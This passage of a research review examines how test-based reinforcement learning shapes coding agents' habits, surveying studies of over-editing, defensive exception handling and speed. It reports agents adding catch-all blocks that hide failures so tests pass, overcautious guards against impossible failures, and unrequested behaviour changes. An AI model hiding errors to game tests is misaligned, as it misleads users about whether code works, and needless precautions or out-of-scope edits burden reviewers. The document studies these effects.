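Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) studied style directly in *Echo Chamber*. They pretrained small models from scratch on known mixtures of data, including three sets of worked mathematics problems. The solutions in two of these sets, TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1, are written as code in recognisably different formats, and those in the third are in ordinary prose. They then trained the models with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, and counted how often each format appeared.

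The models converged on one format, typically within the first pass through the training problems. One model initially wrote 62% of its solutions in the OpenMathInstruct1 format and 28% in the TinyGSM format. The TinyGSM solutions were more accurate, and the model soon wrote almost all its solutions in that format, as the worked example predicts when one habit passes more often.

But training did not always converge on the format that was initially more accurate. When the researchers doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 data in pretraining, the model began with a similar mixture of formats and TinyGSM was still more accurate, yet training converged on OpenMathInstruct1 and overall accuracy fell. A larger model, with 1 billion parameters, converged on prose, even though prose was its rarest format at the start and TinyGSM its most accurate. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the larger model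 had more capacity to answer correctly in prose. If so, initial pass rates are an imperfect guide to which habit training will reinforce, because training can also reinforce a habit with more room for improvement.

Training can make a model's habits more uniform even in details that don't affect the answer. A model pretrained only on TinyGSM used a mixture of quotation marks around its docstrings, then moved to one kind during further training, although Python treats the two kinds the same way.

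The strength of the effect depended on the method. Raising the KL coefficient from 0.001 to 0.01 preserved some prose solutions and kept accuracy on a single attempt about the same. Expert iteration, which collects a model's correct answers and fine-tunes the original model on them, produced only a mild shift towards one format. This fits the filter calculation, since expert iteration comes close to keeping only the passing outputs.

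*Echo Chamber* and *RL's Razor* are compatible, because a model can keep its broad abilities while narrowing how it answers the questions it trains on. But the models were small and solved school mathematics, and an answer format affects the whole solution, so a coding agent's error handling might not change as fast.

### Where the idealised calculation breaks down

In the worked example, habits with equal pass rates don't drift on average, but their frequencies can still change by chance in an individual run. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (Dang, Baek and colleagues, 2025) analyses a model that chooses among several equally good strategies and one bad one. Without a KL penalty, training with either of two standard algorithms left the model using a single good strategy, chosen by chance. Whichever good strategy the model happened to sample more often got a larger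 boost, which made the model sample it even more. Adding the penalty to the simpler algorithm kept the good strategies in their original proportions.

If one passing strategy starts out more common than the others, ordinary updates tend to favour it. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) shows this for GRPO, a widely used algorithm that samples a group of attempts at each task and compares their rewards with the group's average. The effect requires some attempts to fail, because the comparison gives no signal when every attempt has the same reward. This could even strengthen a norm, since a model that already writes minimal patches 70% of the time might write them more often after training, provided that they pass as often as the alternatives.

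Rare habits are at greater risk. If an agent makes eight attempts per task, a habit that appears in 1% of attempts will appear at least once in only about 8% of tasks, so training can seldom reinforce it. The loss of variety can also spread beyond the tasks that cause it. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that models gave less varied answers even to questions they had never solved during training.

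Theorists disagree about how far the narrowing must go. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning amplifies all valid strategies and broadly preserves the starting model's preferences. Rad, Filom and colleagues conclude in *Rate or Fate?* (2026) that under GRPO the correct strategy with the highest initial probability eventually takes over. The two papers rely on different simplifications, so neither settles what happens to a large coding agent in a training run of limited length.

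Common training algorithms limit how much one update can change a token's probability, which is called clipping. If the limit is a 20% increase, a token with a 50% chance can rise to 60%, while one with a 1% chance can rise only to 1.2%. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) describes a dispute over whether clipping favours outputs that were already likely. In the most striking evidence that it does, training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards raised its score on a mathematics benchmark by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. But *Checking the Checkers* (2026) notes that other model families improved little or got worse, and that memorised test questions might explain the gain. If clipping does have this effect, a habit could change even if the reward never scores it.

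A pass/fail reward could also change how much code an agent writes, even though no test measures it. Some algorithms average the update over the tokens in an attempt, so each token in a long failure gets a smaller update than each token in a short one. The reward could also affect length because an agent fails the task if it runs out of steps or context.

Some developers leave out the KL penalty. *SWE-Master* (2026), a training recipe for software engineering agents, removes it so that the model can optimise more aggressively for the tests, and Luo and colleagues note that the general-purpose algorithms DAPO and GSPO also drop it. Dymetman points out that without the penalty, a model that always writes the same passing patch scores as well as one that keeps all the variety of the starting model.

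A very small penalty may not help much either, because a real model cannot represent every distribution. Dymetman gives an example with five possible outputs, three of which pass. One distribution passes 93% of the time and nearly preserves the original proportions among the passing outputs. Another passes 98% of the time but badly distorts those proportions, and it scores higher when β is small enough.

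The calculation uses the pass rate, regardless of why patches pass. Suppose that minimal and defensive patches both fix the bug 80% of the time, but the catch-all block in the defensive patches hides half of their failures from the tests. Defensive patches then pass 90% of the time, as in the worked example, without being correct more often.

In Rad and colleagues' theoretical model of training with unreliable tests, learning still moves towards correct code as long as correct solutions pass more often than incorrect ones, and the tests' mistakes mainly slow it down. In their experiments with a 3-billion-parameter model on Python tasks, learning reversed direction at about the predicted point. But this result treats all incorrect solutions alike. If hiding errors makes an incorrect solution more likely to pass, training can spread that habit even while it improves correctness overall.

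### Predictions to check

The theory predicts different outcomes for the norms, because breaking them affects test results in different ways:

| Norm | How breaking it affects passing | Predicted effect of training |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping changes small | Extra edits may reach the real cause of a bug, or break something that worked | Either direction, depending on which happens more often |
| Safe error handling | Hiding an error can turn a crash into a pass | More hidden errors, mainly on tasks where attempts would otherwise crash |
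| Efficiency | Usually no effect, unless the tests are large or have tight time limits | No consistent change |

Before training, researchers can estimate whether a habit will become more or less common by sampling many attempts from the starting model, sorting them by habit and comparing pass rates within each task. Habits that pass more often should usually become more common, although *Echo Chamber* gives reason to expect exceptions. To measure the change, researchers have to compare the trained model with the starting model rather than with developer patches, since a model may already over-edit before any reinforcement learning.

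If a habit and its alternative pass at different rates, a longer run should move the habit further. A stronger KL penalty should keep it closer to where it began. If the pass rates are equal, repeated runs from the same starting model should move the habit in different directions, or towards whatever that model already did most often. Tasks that the model always passes or always fails should contribute little. *Beyond Execution* (Ouyang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reports that when nearly all of a code-writing model's attempts failed, test rewards gave it almost nothing to learn from.

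The most direct check would be to change only the tests. In the shop example, patch B would fail a test that requires an error when an order has no amount. If the theory is right, adding such tests throughout the training tasks should reverse the drift towards catch-all blocks, while adding the same number of tests that both habits pass equally often should not.

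## Do current agents change only what the task needs?

Published studies of over-editing seem to contradict one another. Some find that agents' successful patches are much larger than developers' patches, while another finds that most models leave less unneeded code than developers do. These studies mainly examine finished models, so they show what agents do by default but not which stage of training is responsible.

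### Bugs with a known fix

Measuring over-editing directly requires knowing how small the fix could have been. In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) added bugs to working code, so that undoing them is a known minimal fix. They took 400 short Python functions from BigCodeBench, a public set of programming problems with tests, and put one or two small bugs into each, such as `<` in place of `<=` or a list index that is off by one. They used a function only if the bugs made its tests fail. The minimal fix changes a single token in half of the functions and never affects more than two lines.

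Each model received a description of the function, the buggy code and a request to fix and complete it. The researchers then compared the model's version m and the known fix g with the buggy version b:

E = d(m, b) − d(g, b)

Here d is the smallest number of token insertions, deletions and replacements that would turn one version into the other, divided by the number of tokens in the longer version. E, the excess edit distance, is zero if the model changed as much as the known fix did, and positive if it changed more.

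In the shop example, the body of the buggy function has 26 tokens. Patch A, the one-line correction, inserts 9 more, so its distance from the buggy version is 9/35, or 0.26. Patch B also adds the catch-all block, for a total of 17 new tokens and a distance of 17/43, or 0.40. If patch A is the known fix, patch B has an excess of 0.14.

Across 50 combinations of model and reasoning setting, the average excess for repairs that passed the tests was 0.195. In a function of average length, about 30 inserted tokens would produce that result, although the real fix usually takes one or two. The models differed widely, as these results without extended reasoning show:

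| Model | Repairs that passed the tests | Average excess |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.8% | 0.070 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 87.8% | 0.101 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 86.0% | 0.129 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 84.0% | 0.152 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.5% | 0.275 |
| GPT-5.5 | 80.8% | 0.299 |
| GPT-5.4 | 77.0% | 0.327 |

Over-editing is evidently not the price of being good at repairs, since the models that passed most often also tended to change the least.

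The most extreme example in the paper is a function with an off-by-one error on one line. GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60 that validated the inputs, converted data types, masked missing values and resampled a curve. Fixing only the faulty line passes the same five tests. Zhu and colleagues gave this function to 20 models, five times each. The size of the repair depended largely on the model. Among the models that passed every time, the median number of added lines ranged from 2 to 60.

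Most repairs were much less extreme. On an expanded set of 2,000 buggy functions, five leading models produced 8,195 repairs that passed. About a third changed no more than the known fix did, and 530 had an excess of at least 0.5. GPT-5.5 sorted these 530 heavy over-edits into categories, which can overlap:

| What the repair did | Share of heavy over-edits |
|---|---|
| Added broad validation, checks or fallbacks | 64.2% |
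| Solved the task again instead of patching the existing solution | 63.2% |
| Changed the function's outputs or side effects | 34.7% |
| Added features, such as extra plotting | 23.6% |
| Added backup resources or hardcoded data | 3.2% |

In one case, the function only needed to accept numeric text that it had wrongly rejected, but GPT-5.5 also added JSON parsing, special handling for several data types, and new plot labels. GPT-5.5 wrote 213 of the 530 repairs, and without them the share with defensive additions falls to 53.0%. Five models independently labelled a sample and mostly agreed on which repairs had defensive additions.

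Human judgements support the measure. Three experienced developers compared 100 pairs of passing repairs without knowing which models had written them. When a majority found one repair easier to review, that repair had the lower excess in 94.8% of cases. In a separate check of 100 repairs with high excess, one annotator found unnecessary edits in 79 and valid alternative fixes in 17, and could not decide about the other 4.

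The results may not carry over fully to coding agents. The functions average only about ten lines, and the models could not explore a repository or run tests. The request to "complete" the function could also suggest that something is missing. The excess falls when the prompt includes an instruction to preserve the existing code, so some of it comes from how models interpret a vague request.

### Patch size in whole repositories

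Nobody knows the minimal fix for a typical bug in a real repository, so researchers usually compare an agent's patch with the developer patch. Luo, Keung and colleagues (2026), in *Refine After Generation*, did this for 28 systems on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard as of November 2025. For each successful patch, they divided the number of lines added or deleted by the number for the developer patch, then averaged these ratios for each system.

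All 28 systems changed more lines than the developers, and the median system changed 122% more. Its patches also touched 13% more files and added 44% more branching.

Some of the difference comes from files that are not part of the fix. Luo and colleagues found that some systems left tests or scripts for reproducing the bug in their patches. The three systems with the largest patches did this most often, and one of them produced patches that averaged about 150 times the size of the developers' patches. Five systems never left such files, but their patches were still 18% to 98% larger than the developers'.

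Higher-ranked systems produced larger patches, as did systems that repeatedly revise a candidate patch. Both effects were modest, and the systems differ in many other ways, so these comparisons cannot show that pursuing higher scores made the patches larger.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that research on coding agents neglects the people who use them, and cite patch size as one symptom. They compared the lengths, in characters, of successful patches from models that all ran in the same simple agent, mini-SWE-agent. They first removed new files, non-Python files and test changes from both the agents' and the developers' patches, so that stray scripts could not affect the result.

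Newer models tended to write longer patches relative to the developers'. For every model, more than 15% of successful patches were over 1.5 times as long as the developer's. Patch length had little relation to how many tasks a model solved.

Two smaller models, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, classified why patches were longer. They reported verbose implementation in about 60% of the longer patches, changes beyond the scope of the task in 50% to 65%, and overly defensive code in 20% to 30%. However, the prompt instructed them to assume that the developer patch was minimal and optimal, so they would count useful additions as faults too.

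Excess editing has not grown over time in every developer's models, either. In Zhu and colleagues' data, excess edits without extended reasoning fell from 0.278 for Claude Sonnet 3.5 to 0.101 for Sonnet 4.6, but rose from 0.201 for DeepSeek V3 to 0.275 for V3.2. For OpenAI's models, they rose from 0.310 for GPT-4.1 to 0.397 for GPT-5, then fell to 0.299 for GPT-5.5. The trend evidently differs by developer, so the average is little help in predicting the next model.

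### Removing one block at a time

A patch can be larger than the developer's and still contain nothing superfluous, for example because it handles a case that the developer overlooked. Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026), in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, therefore tested whether each part of a patch was necessary. They examined 7,660 successful patches that 18 models had written in GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent that runs in a terminal. Their method works as follows:

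1. Split the patch into blocks of adjacent changed lines. Blocks with at most one unchanged line between them count as one block, and so does a new file.
2. Restore one block to its original state and leave the rest of the patch in place.
3. Rerun the task's fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests. If any test fails, the block is needed. If they all pass, it is unneeded.
4. Put the block back and repeat the process for the next one.

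A patch's code necessity is the fraction of its code blocks that are needed to pass the tests. Goel and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which a date-reading function raises an error on empty text when it should return nothing. An agent fixes the bug, adds a type check and a debug message, and renames a variable, in four separate blocks. Only the fix is needed, so the necessity is 1/4.

The researchers also graded developer patches the same way. The results would be hard to interpret without this baseline, because the tests don't cover everything developers do on purpose. On SWE-bench Verified, 33% of the developers' code blocks were unneeded by this standard.

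The comparison of patch sizes depends heavily on which lines count. These are the results for the median model on SWE-bench Verified:

| Lines counted | Agent's lines for each line in the developer patch |
|---|---|
| All changes | 2.33 |
| Everything outside test files | 1.09 |
| Code only | 0.86 |

The figure of 2.33 is close to what Luo and colleagues found, but it is not a like-for-like comparison because it counts the agents' tests but not the developers'. SWE-bench stores the developers' test changes separately from the developer patch.

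On SWE-bench Verified, 61% of the agents' extra edits (test edits and unneeded blocks) were tests, 21% were code, 13% were documentation, and 5% were comments and formatting. A maintainer might welcome many of the tests. When Goel and colleagues put artificial bugs into the patched code, the agents' tests caught 68.1% of them, compared with 45.6% for the repository's existing tests in the same files and 77.1% for the benchmark's tests.

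For the code itself, average necessity was 0.887 for agents and 0.864 for developers. Eleven of the 18 models left significantly less unneeded code than the developers, four showed no significant difference, and three left more. The last three were all Gemini Flash models, and they also changed over 30% more lines of code than the developers.

Many patches contain only one code block, which is needed by definition, and these raise both averages. Among patches with at least two blocks, the averages fall to about 0.75 for agents and 0.73 for developers. So on average, about a quarter of the blocks in such a patch are unneeded by this test, whether an agent or a developer wrote it.

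### Blocks that the tests miss

A block that isn't needed to pass the tests may still do something the task calls for. Suppose an issue reports that a function fails on blank input, and the developer handles both empty text and text made up of spaces. If the tests cover only empty text, they will pass without the code for spaces.

Goel and colleagues looked for such cases with a stricter check. For each block classified as unneeded, GPT-6.1 Sol wrote short scripts that called the changed code with various inputs. The researchers ran these scripts on the full patch, on the patch without the block, and on the developer's version. If removing the block changed the results, and the full patch behaved like the developer's version, they reclassified the block as needed.

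This reversed the comparison. Agents' necessity rose to 0.925, but developers' rose to 0.970. Twelve models now scored significantly below the developers, and none scored significantly above them.

However, the check favours developers because it uses their own patch as the reference. A developer's block counts as needed if removing it has any effect that the scripts detect. An agent's block must also match the developer's behaviour, so it fails if it handles an untested case sensibly but differently. The scripts detected an effect for 84% of the developers' unneeded blocks and 89% of the agents'. All the developers' blocks with a detected effect passed the stricter check, but only 35% of the agents' unneeded blocks did.

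A third check counts a block as needed if removing it changes behaviour in any way. Agents again come out slightly ahead, but the check is too lenient because it also counts unrequested changes as needed.

| A block is needed if removing it ... | Agents | Developers |
|---|---|---|
| makes a benchmark test fail | 0.887 | 0.864 |
| makes a test fail, or changes behaviour that the developer's version shares | 0.925 | 0.970 |
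| makes a test fail, or changes behaviour at all | 0.978 | 0.970 |

We therefore can't tell from the data whether agents or developers write leaner code on these tasks, but one kind of surplus is fairly clear. For 1,586 of the agents' blocks, the developer's version behaved like the agent's patch with that block removed, which means the agent had changed behaviour that the developer left alone. That is about one block for every four successful patches. Some of these changes may be improvements, but a maintainer would have to notice and assess them without help from the benchmark's tests.

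### Longer tasks

Results on DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 longer tasks in five programming languages, were less favourable to agents. These tasks require new features, and the average patch has about six times as many blocks. Code made up 58% of the extra edits, compared with 21% on SWE-bench Verified. Average necessity was 0.797 for agents and 0.785 for developers, and no model was significantly better than the developers.

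Models that solved more DeepSWE tasks also tended to leave more unneeded code. The rank correlation between success and necessity was −0.59 across 17 models, and still −0.52 after adjusting for which tasks each model had solved. For example, GPT-6.1 Sol solved 68.1% of DeepSWE tasks with a necessity of 0.767, while Claude Opus 4.8 solved 49.6% with a necessity of 0.866. On SWE-bench Verified, the correlation was only −0.10.

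This correlation could be an early sign that selecting for success encourages surplus code, but there are other explanations. A stronger model might implement more of what a feature request implies, including parts that the tests don't check. The scripts that could reveal such cases ran only on SWE-bench Verified. The 17 models also come from four providers, so habits shared within a model family could produce much of the correlation. A high success rate doesn't require low necessity, since Kimi K3 solved 66.4% of the tasks with a necessity of 0.822.

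### Leftovers and trimming

Surplus code may be left over from ideas the agent tried and abandoned, in which case a cleanup tool could solve the problem. If the agent writes the surplus as part of its intended fix, the problem lies more in how the model writes code.

*TRIM* (Mathai, Maniatis and colleagues, 2026) attributes unnecessary changes to failed attempts that agents leave in their code. In one example, an agent fixed a Linux memory leak with 21 changed lines after three rounds of editing and testing. Only three of those lines were necessary, and they matched the developer's fix. The rest included changes from the first two rounds, which had failed.

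Their tool, TRIM, uses the record of the agent's work to find such leftovers. It first tries removing all the edits made between two test runs, then all the edits to one file, and finally individual edits. After each removal, it reruns the tests available to the agent and keeps the removal only if they still pass and the patch is shorter. Starting with large groups saves time, which matters because each Linux test takes about 30 minutes.

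TRIM removed 17.9% to 32.9% of the changed lines from Linux patches by four agents. On SWE-bench Verified, it removed 20.0% of the changed lines in existing files from 327 patches that SWE-agent wrote with Claude Sonnet 4, but it found nothing to remove in 237 of them. TRIM cannot divide a single edit, so it misses surplus code that the agent wrote in the same step as the fix.

Goel and colleagues found that most unneeded code came from steps that wrote the intended fix. They traced each block to the last step that changed it, and a model labelled the purpose of that step. Of 3,987 unneeded code blocks on SWE-bench Verified, 83% came from writing the fix and only 154 (about 4%) from exploring, reproducing and probing the bug. Some of the disagreement may come from the labels, since a failed attempt at a fix can look like a fix. The agents and models also differed. Still, forgotten debugging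 code seems unlikely to explain much of the surplus in the newer models.

Trimming with tests also removes code that should stay. Goel and colleagues tried removing blocks of code whenever the agent's own tests and the repository's existing tests still passed without them. This removed 67% of the unneeded code, by the stricter check, but more than half of the code it removed was needed. After trimming, 11% of the patches no longer solved the task. When they instead asked models to justify each part of their own patches and drop any part they couldn't justify, about two thirds of the dropped code was unneeded, but the models removed only 36% of the unneeded code.

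Luo and colleagues had more success with a small model trained to rewrite finished patches. SWE-agent's patches were on average 691% larger than the developers' before rewriting and 25% larger after, and 24 more tasks passed. Patches can therefore be shortened without making them less correct, although some of the reduction may have come from deleting stray scripts.

### Which measure fits the norm

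The three measures give conflicting results even for the shop function's patches. Patch A is the one-line correction, patch B adds a catch-all block, and patch C corrects the same line but searches the whole list for every order.

| Patch | Lines added or removed | Excess edit distance | Code necessity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 13 | 0.14 | 1 |
| C | 2 | 0.12 | 1 |

Patch B gets a perfect necessity score because its extra indentation changes every line of the function's body. The whole body then counts as one block, so undoing that block brings back the bug. Necessity can detect an unneeded change elsewhere in the repository, but not surplus code wrapped around the fix. Excess edit distance detects that surplus, but it also penalises patch C, even though C changes only the faulty line and its real fault is its running time.

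Comparisons of size also depend on how researchers average. Suppose developers change 2 lines for one task and 50 for another, and an agent changes 10 and 40. The agent's patches are on average 2.9 times as large, because it changed five times as many lines on the small task, but it changed fewer lines in total (50 versus 52). Luo and colleagues and Wang and colleagues average the ratios, which gives small fixes a lot of influence. Goel and colleagues compare totals to get their figure of 0.86 for code.

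Total patch size measures some of the work a patch creates for reviewers, but it counts a useful test the same as a needless rewrite. For small repairs, excess edit distance is the best measure because the necessary change is known and the results agree with reviewers' preferences. By this measure, many models released up to early 2026 changed more than the task needed by default, while the best Claude models came close to making only the necessary changes.

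For larger tasks, it is fairer to compare agents with developers, using the same test for both. Most of the newer models that Goel and colleagues examined do at least as well as developers when the benchmark's tests determine which changes are needed. Models may have improved somewhat since Zhu and colleagues' study, in which OpenAI's models were among the worst over-editors. The later GPT-5.6 Luna had the highest necessity of all 18 models on SWE-bench Verified and changed 26% fewer lines of code than the developers. However, the tasks and the agent's own instructions also differed, so the improvement may not be entirely due to the model.

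Developers are a reasonable standard for how much code to change, but an unrequested change is still a fault even if the agent matches them on average. The clearest examples in the repository data are the blocks that alter behaviour the developer left alone. A patch can contain such a block and still be shorter than the developer's.

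## Do agents handle errors and running costs as careful engineers do?

Broad checks and fallbacks were the most common additions in the heavy over-edits that Zhu and colleagues examined. But the size of a patch doesn't show whether it handles errors well, because a one-line change can hide a failure that a longer one can handle properly. Size doesn't show how fast the code runs either. In the shop example, patch C changes a single line and makes the function far slower on long lists.

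### What the norm for errors requires

In most modern languages, a failed operation raises an exception. The current function stops, and the error passes up through the calling functions until some code catches it or the program ends with a message naming the error and the line. Careful engineers catch an error where the code can handle it usefully, let every other error surface, and never invent a value to hide a failure.

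A program might download exchange rates before it prints invoices. If the connection times out, the program can try again, so it should catch that error. If the downloaded file has no rate for the euro, the program can't supply one, so it should let the error surface. Carrying on with a rate of 1 would put wrong amounts on the invoices, and the mistake might go unnoticed for weeks. Some default values are correct, though, such as an empty string for a customer who has no middle name.

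A broad catch breaks the norm by treating every kind of error alike, including kinds the programmer never foresaw. A silent fallback breaks it by replacing a failed result with a default without reporting the failure. Patch B in the shop example does both. A needless check, which guards against something that cannot happen, is a milder fault because it hides no errors, but it gives reviewers more to read and makes the case look possible to later programmers.

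### How hiding an error can pay

The best-known complaint about this habit is a post on X by Karpathy (2025), a founding member of OpenAI. He wrote that models are "mortally terrified of exceptions", even extremely unlikely ones, and that exceptions are a normal part of development. He wondered what AI companies were doing to the models during reinforcement learning and jokingly asked for better rewards when exceptions occur, but he didn't explain how the rewards would cause the habit.

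The usual explanation is that catching an exception can turn a failing test into a passing one. Suppose an agent writes this function for the shop:

```python
def shipping_cost(order, rates):
    try:
        return rates[order["country"]] * order["weight"]
    except Exception:
        return 0
```

The table of rates uses codes such as "DE", but the orders contain full names such as "Germany", so the lookup fails every time and every parcel ships free. One of the project's tests places an order and checks that the confirmation page lists the right items. The failed lookup would crash the page and make the test fail, but the catch-all block catches the error, so the page loads and the test passes.

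The block would help only with tests that run a line of code without checking its result. It would not help with a test that checks the shipping cost itself, because 0 is the wrong answer. But a pass/fail reward usually requires every test to pass, so the agent gets no reward if even one test of something else crashes. The block should help less if the agent can reproduce the crash, because it can then correct the country names instead.

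Tests can reward good error handling too. One agent prompt in *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* recommends preparing for inputs well beyond the reported example "because the hidden tests probe exactly those". It also asks the agent to decide deliberately whether each bad input should raise a specific error or return a documented value, and to use few guards. A model trained on such tests could learn this care, or it could learn only that adding more guards tends to pass more tests.

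A needless check should earn no reward in training on tests, because a case that never arises cannot change a test result. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Defense in Coding Agents Begins at Silent Forks*, found much the same for superfluous test runs. A small model succeeded in 97.8% of its over-cautious runs and 96.5% of its other runs. If training on tests does spread needless checks, it probably does so indirectly, by teaching a general habit of guarding against errors that helps on other tasks.

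### Exception handling in agents' and people's code

Few studies directly compare how agents and people handle errors. *AIRA* (Parris, 2026) does so with a scanner that searches code for patterns that can conceal failure, such as catching an error and reporting success anyway. Its largest study compared 955 files from agents' pull requests with 955 from people's, matched by programming language and file size.

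The files attributed to AI had 0.435 high-severity findings each, compared with 0.242 for the human files, an excess of 80%. The results of the individual checks were more mixed:

| Check | Failures in AI-attributed files | Failures in human files |
|---|---|---|
| Exception handling | 263 | 185 |
| Fallbacks | 33 | 35 |
| Ambiguous return values | 30 | 32 |
| Overstated confidence in degraded results | 43 | 45 |
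| Unsupervised background tasks | 80 | 96 |

The 80% excess depends on how the scanner grades severity, and it falls to 31% when findings of every severity are counted. The scanner grades by fixed rules, and in an earlier scan the fallback check produced only low-severity findings and the background-task check only medium ones. People did as badly as agents, or worse, on those two checks, so the checks probably contributed little to the 80% figure.

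The AI-attributed files also came from fewer repositories than the human files, 135 against 279, and averaged about seven per repository, while the human files were limited to four. A few projects that use broad catches everywhere could therefore raise the AI figure considerably, and Parris gives no margins of error for the comparison. In his smaller pilot, a single file accounted for 22 of the 32 high-severity findings in the human TypeScript sample. Matching by language and size also doesn't ensure that the files do similar jobs. A web server needs more catch-all blocks than a mathematics library, and the scanner cannot determine whether a particular block is appropriate.

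The exception-handling result still deserves some weight because the pilot found a difference in the same direction (61 failures against 43). It suggests that agents use questionable exception handling somewhat more often than people do, though how much more is uncertain. The study provides no evidence that agents use more fallbacks.

Parris also had a language model, MiniMax M2, audit some of the code the scanner had flagged. The scanner reported 15 failed checks across two files, and the model passed all 15. He interprets this as the same tendency to suppress failure. But many of the scanner's flags are not real defects, so the disagreement does not establish whether the scanner or the model was wrong.

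Earlier models may have been less prone to adding checks. *From Misuse to Mastery* (2023) reviewed ChatGPT's code for 92 tasks and found misused try-catch blocks in 5. In Improta and colleagues' paired functions, the AI versions had about half as many branches as the human ones, which is hard to reconcile with a universal tendency to add checks. But those models wrote single functions from short descriptions, and a coding agent that has to keep a whole repository's tests passing has more reason to guard against crashes.

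Practitioners still complain about newer agents. A developer quoted in *The Coming Loop* (2026) writes that models respond to a local failure by adding a local defence, when the better fix is to make the bad state impossible. He finds that models keep handling errors that can no longer occur, even after somebody has made that fix. He saw very little improvement by June 2026. This is one person's experience, but a scanner would have trouble finding the fault he describes, because recognising a needless check requires knowing what the rest of the program guarantees.

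### Other explanations for the caution

Human ratings could produce the same habit without any tests. Developers often train models on people's ratings of the models' answers, and someone who runs a program once may prefer a plausible wrong number to a crash. Parris favours this explanation but did not compare a model before and after such training.

*AppForge* (2025), a benchmark in which models build Android apps, presents GPT-5's null checks and fallbacks "beyond basic requirements" as an example of robust programming. One fallback opens the app's own details page in the phone's settings if the phone lacks the expected screen. This is sensible because manufacturers modify Android, and a rater would be right to reward it. It would be a problem, though, if a model learned to add fallbacks whether or not there was such a reason for them.

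Models may also have learned the habit from human code. *Studying the Prevalence of Exception Handling Anti-Patterns* (2017) searched 16 open-source projects for 19 known bad patterns. It found some of them in every project, and each pattern appeared in at least one project. Tutorials may be worse, since a short example can wrap everything in a catch-all block just to keep running.

Imitation alone would not make agents worse than the people they learned from, but it could explain the gap in Parris's data if the training data contained many more tutorials and hobby projects than the pull requests he sampled. The 2023 result is weak evidence against this explanation, because ChatGPT had also learned from public code and seldom misused try-catch blocks. That result covers only one model and a small set of tasks, though.

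Agents may also be cautious because they don't know which inputs can occur. An engineer at the shop may know that the checkout page never saves an order without an amount. An agent that has read only two of the project's files doesn't know this, so adding a check is a reasonable precaution. If this is the main reason for their caution, agents will probably stop adding the check once they have evidence that every saved order has an amount.

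### When a failure cannot happen

*ParanoiaEval* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) runs a version of this test on 200 pairs of tasks built from 50 repositories. The tasks in each pair differ only in one fact about a risk. In a quarter of the pairs, that fact rules out a particular failure, for example because the type system excludes invalid input or calls never overlap. Any guard, fallback or check against that failure is then unnecessary. The fact appears as a plain statement or in the code, never as an instruction such as "do not add checks". Two experts confirmed that an agent would come across it while doing the task.

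Eight models from Anthropic and OpenAI attempted each task three times. One of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, also judged whether each run contained an unnecessary precaution, and its judgements matched human labels in 96.5% of a held-out sample. When a failure could not occur, agents still guarded against it in 39.2% of runs without evidence that it was impossible and in 30.2% of runs with that evidence. Missing knowledge therefore explains some of these precautions but not most of them. The figures include checks run during the work as well as guards left in the code, so they don't measure exception handling alone.

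The agents responded much more strongly to limits set by the user. The rate of excess precautions fell from 78.5% to 26.4% when the instruction stated how much checking the user wanted, and from 54.0% to 19.3% when it said the user had already accepted a risk. Agents are evidently better at following a stated limit than at working out from the code that a precaution is pointless.

Luo and colleagues found a similar contrast in experiments with current models. When the instruction didn't specify how much to test, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and two open-weight models tested more than necessary in 64% to 98% of runs. When it did, they exceeded the specified amount in 3% to 21% of runs.

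The models in *ParanoiaEval* varied widely in how often they took precautions against impossible failures:

| Model | Tasks completed, all types | Runs with a precaution against an impossible failure |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 95.8% | 48.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 92.2% | 42.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.6% | 28.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.4% | 23.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90.3% | 12.7% |

Anthropic's most capable model in the study was thus the most prone to needless precautions, although the company's models did best on Zhu and colleagues' measure of over-editing. An agent can make small repairs and still be overcautious when a task involves some risk. Sonnet 4.6 did well mainly because it seldom took these precautions, with or without the evidence.

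Across all four types of task, 92.7% of the runs with an excess precaution still passed the tests. Twenty experienced developers rated 800 of the successful runs without knowing which ones the judge had flagged. For tasks with an impossible failure, they would have accepted 45% of the flagged runs without changes, compared with 78% of the others. That weakens the simplest version of the human-ratings explanation, because developers who look carefully don't prefer the extra caution, though raters who see only a short answer and its output might.

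### What ordinary tests register about speed

Most tests compare a program's output with the right answer, so a slow but correct program fails only if it exceeds a time limit. Patch C searches the whole list once for every order, so 14,000 orders take about 200 million comparisons (14,000 × 14,000). At 20 million comparisons a second, that takes about ten seconds, so a test with a ten-second limit would catch the patch only if the list had more than about 14,000 orders. A patch that only tripled the running time would probably pass even with a list that long. Tests also miss excess memory use unless the program runs out of memory. *PerfAgent* (2026) points out that benchmarks based on resolving issues require only that a patch be correct.

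Stricter time limits would sometimes fail good code, because the same program's running time varies with the processor, the contents of its cache and whatever else the machine is doing.

An audit of the SWE-Perf benchmark shows that ordinary tests measure speed poorly. The benchmark has 140 tasks based on pull requests that improved performance, and it measures speed with the projects' existing unit tests. In *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) reran the experts' patches three times on each of four types of cloud machine. Only 48 of the 140 patches were faster than the original code every time, and only 11 consistently met the benchmark's own standard for a real improvement.

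By SWE-Perf's conservative measure, which counts only statistically supported gains, the median expert patch reduced running time by just 0.03%. The median reduction was more than half on two other benchmarks, GSO and SWE-fficiency, which use workloads written or selected to expose slow code. The benchmarks also contain different optimisations, so the tests may not account for the whole difference. Still, if unit tests can hardly detect experts' deliberate improvements, they are unlikely to detect inefficiency that an agent introduces by accident.

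### Agents' speedups compared with experts'

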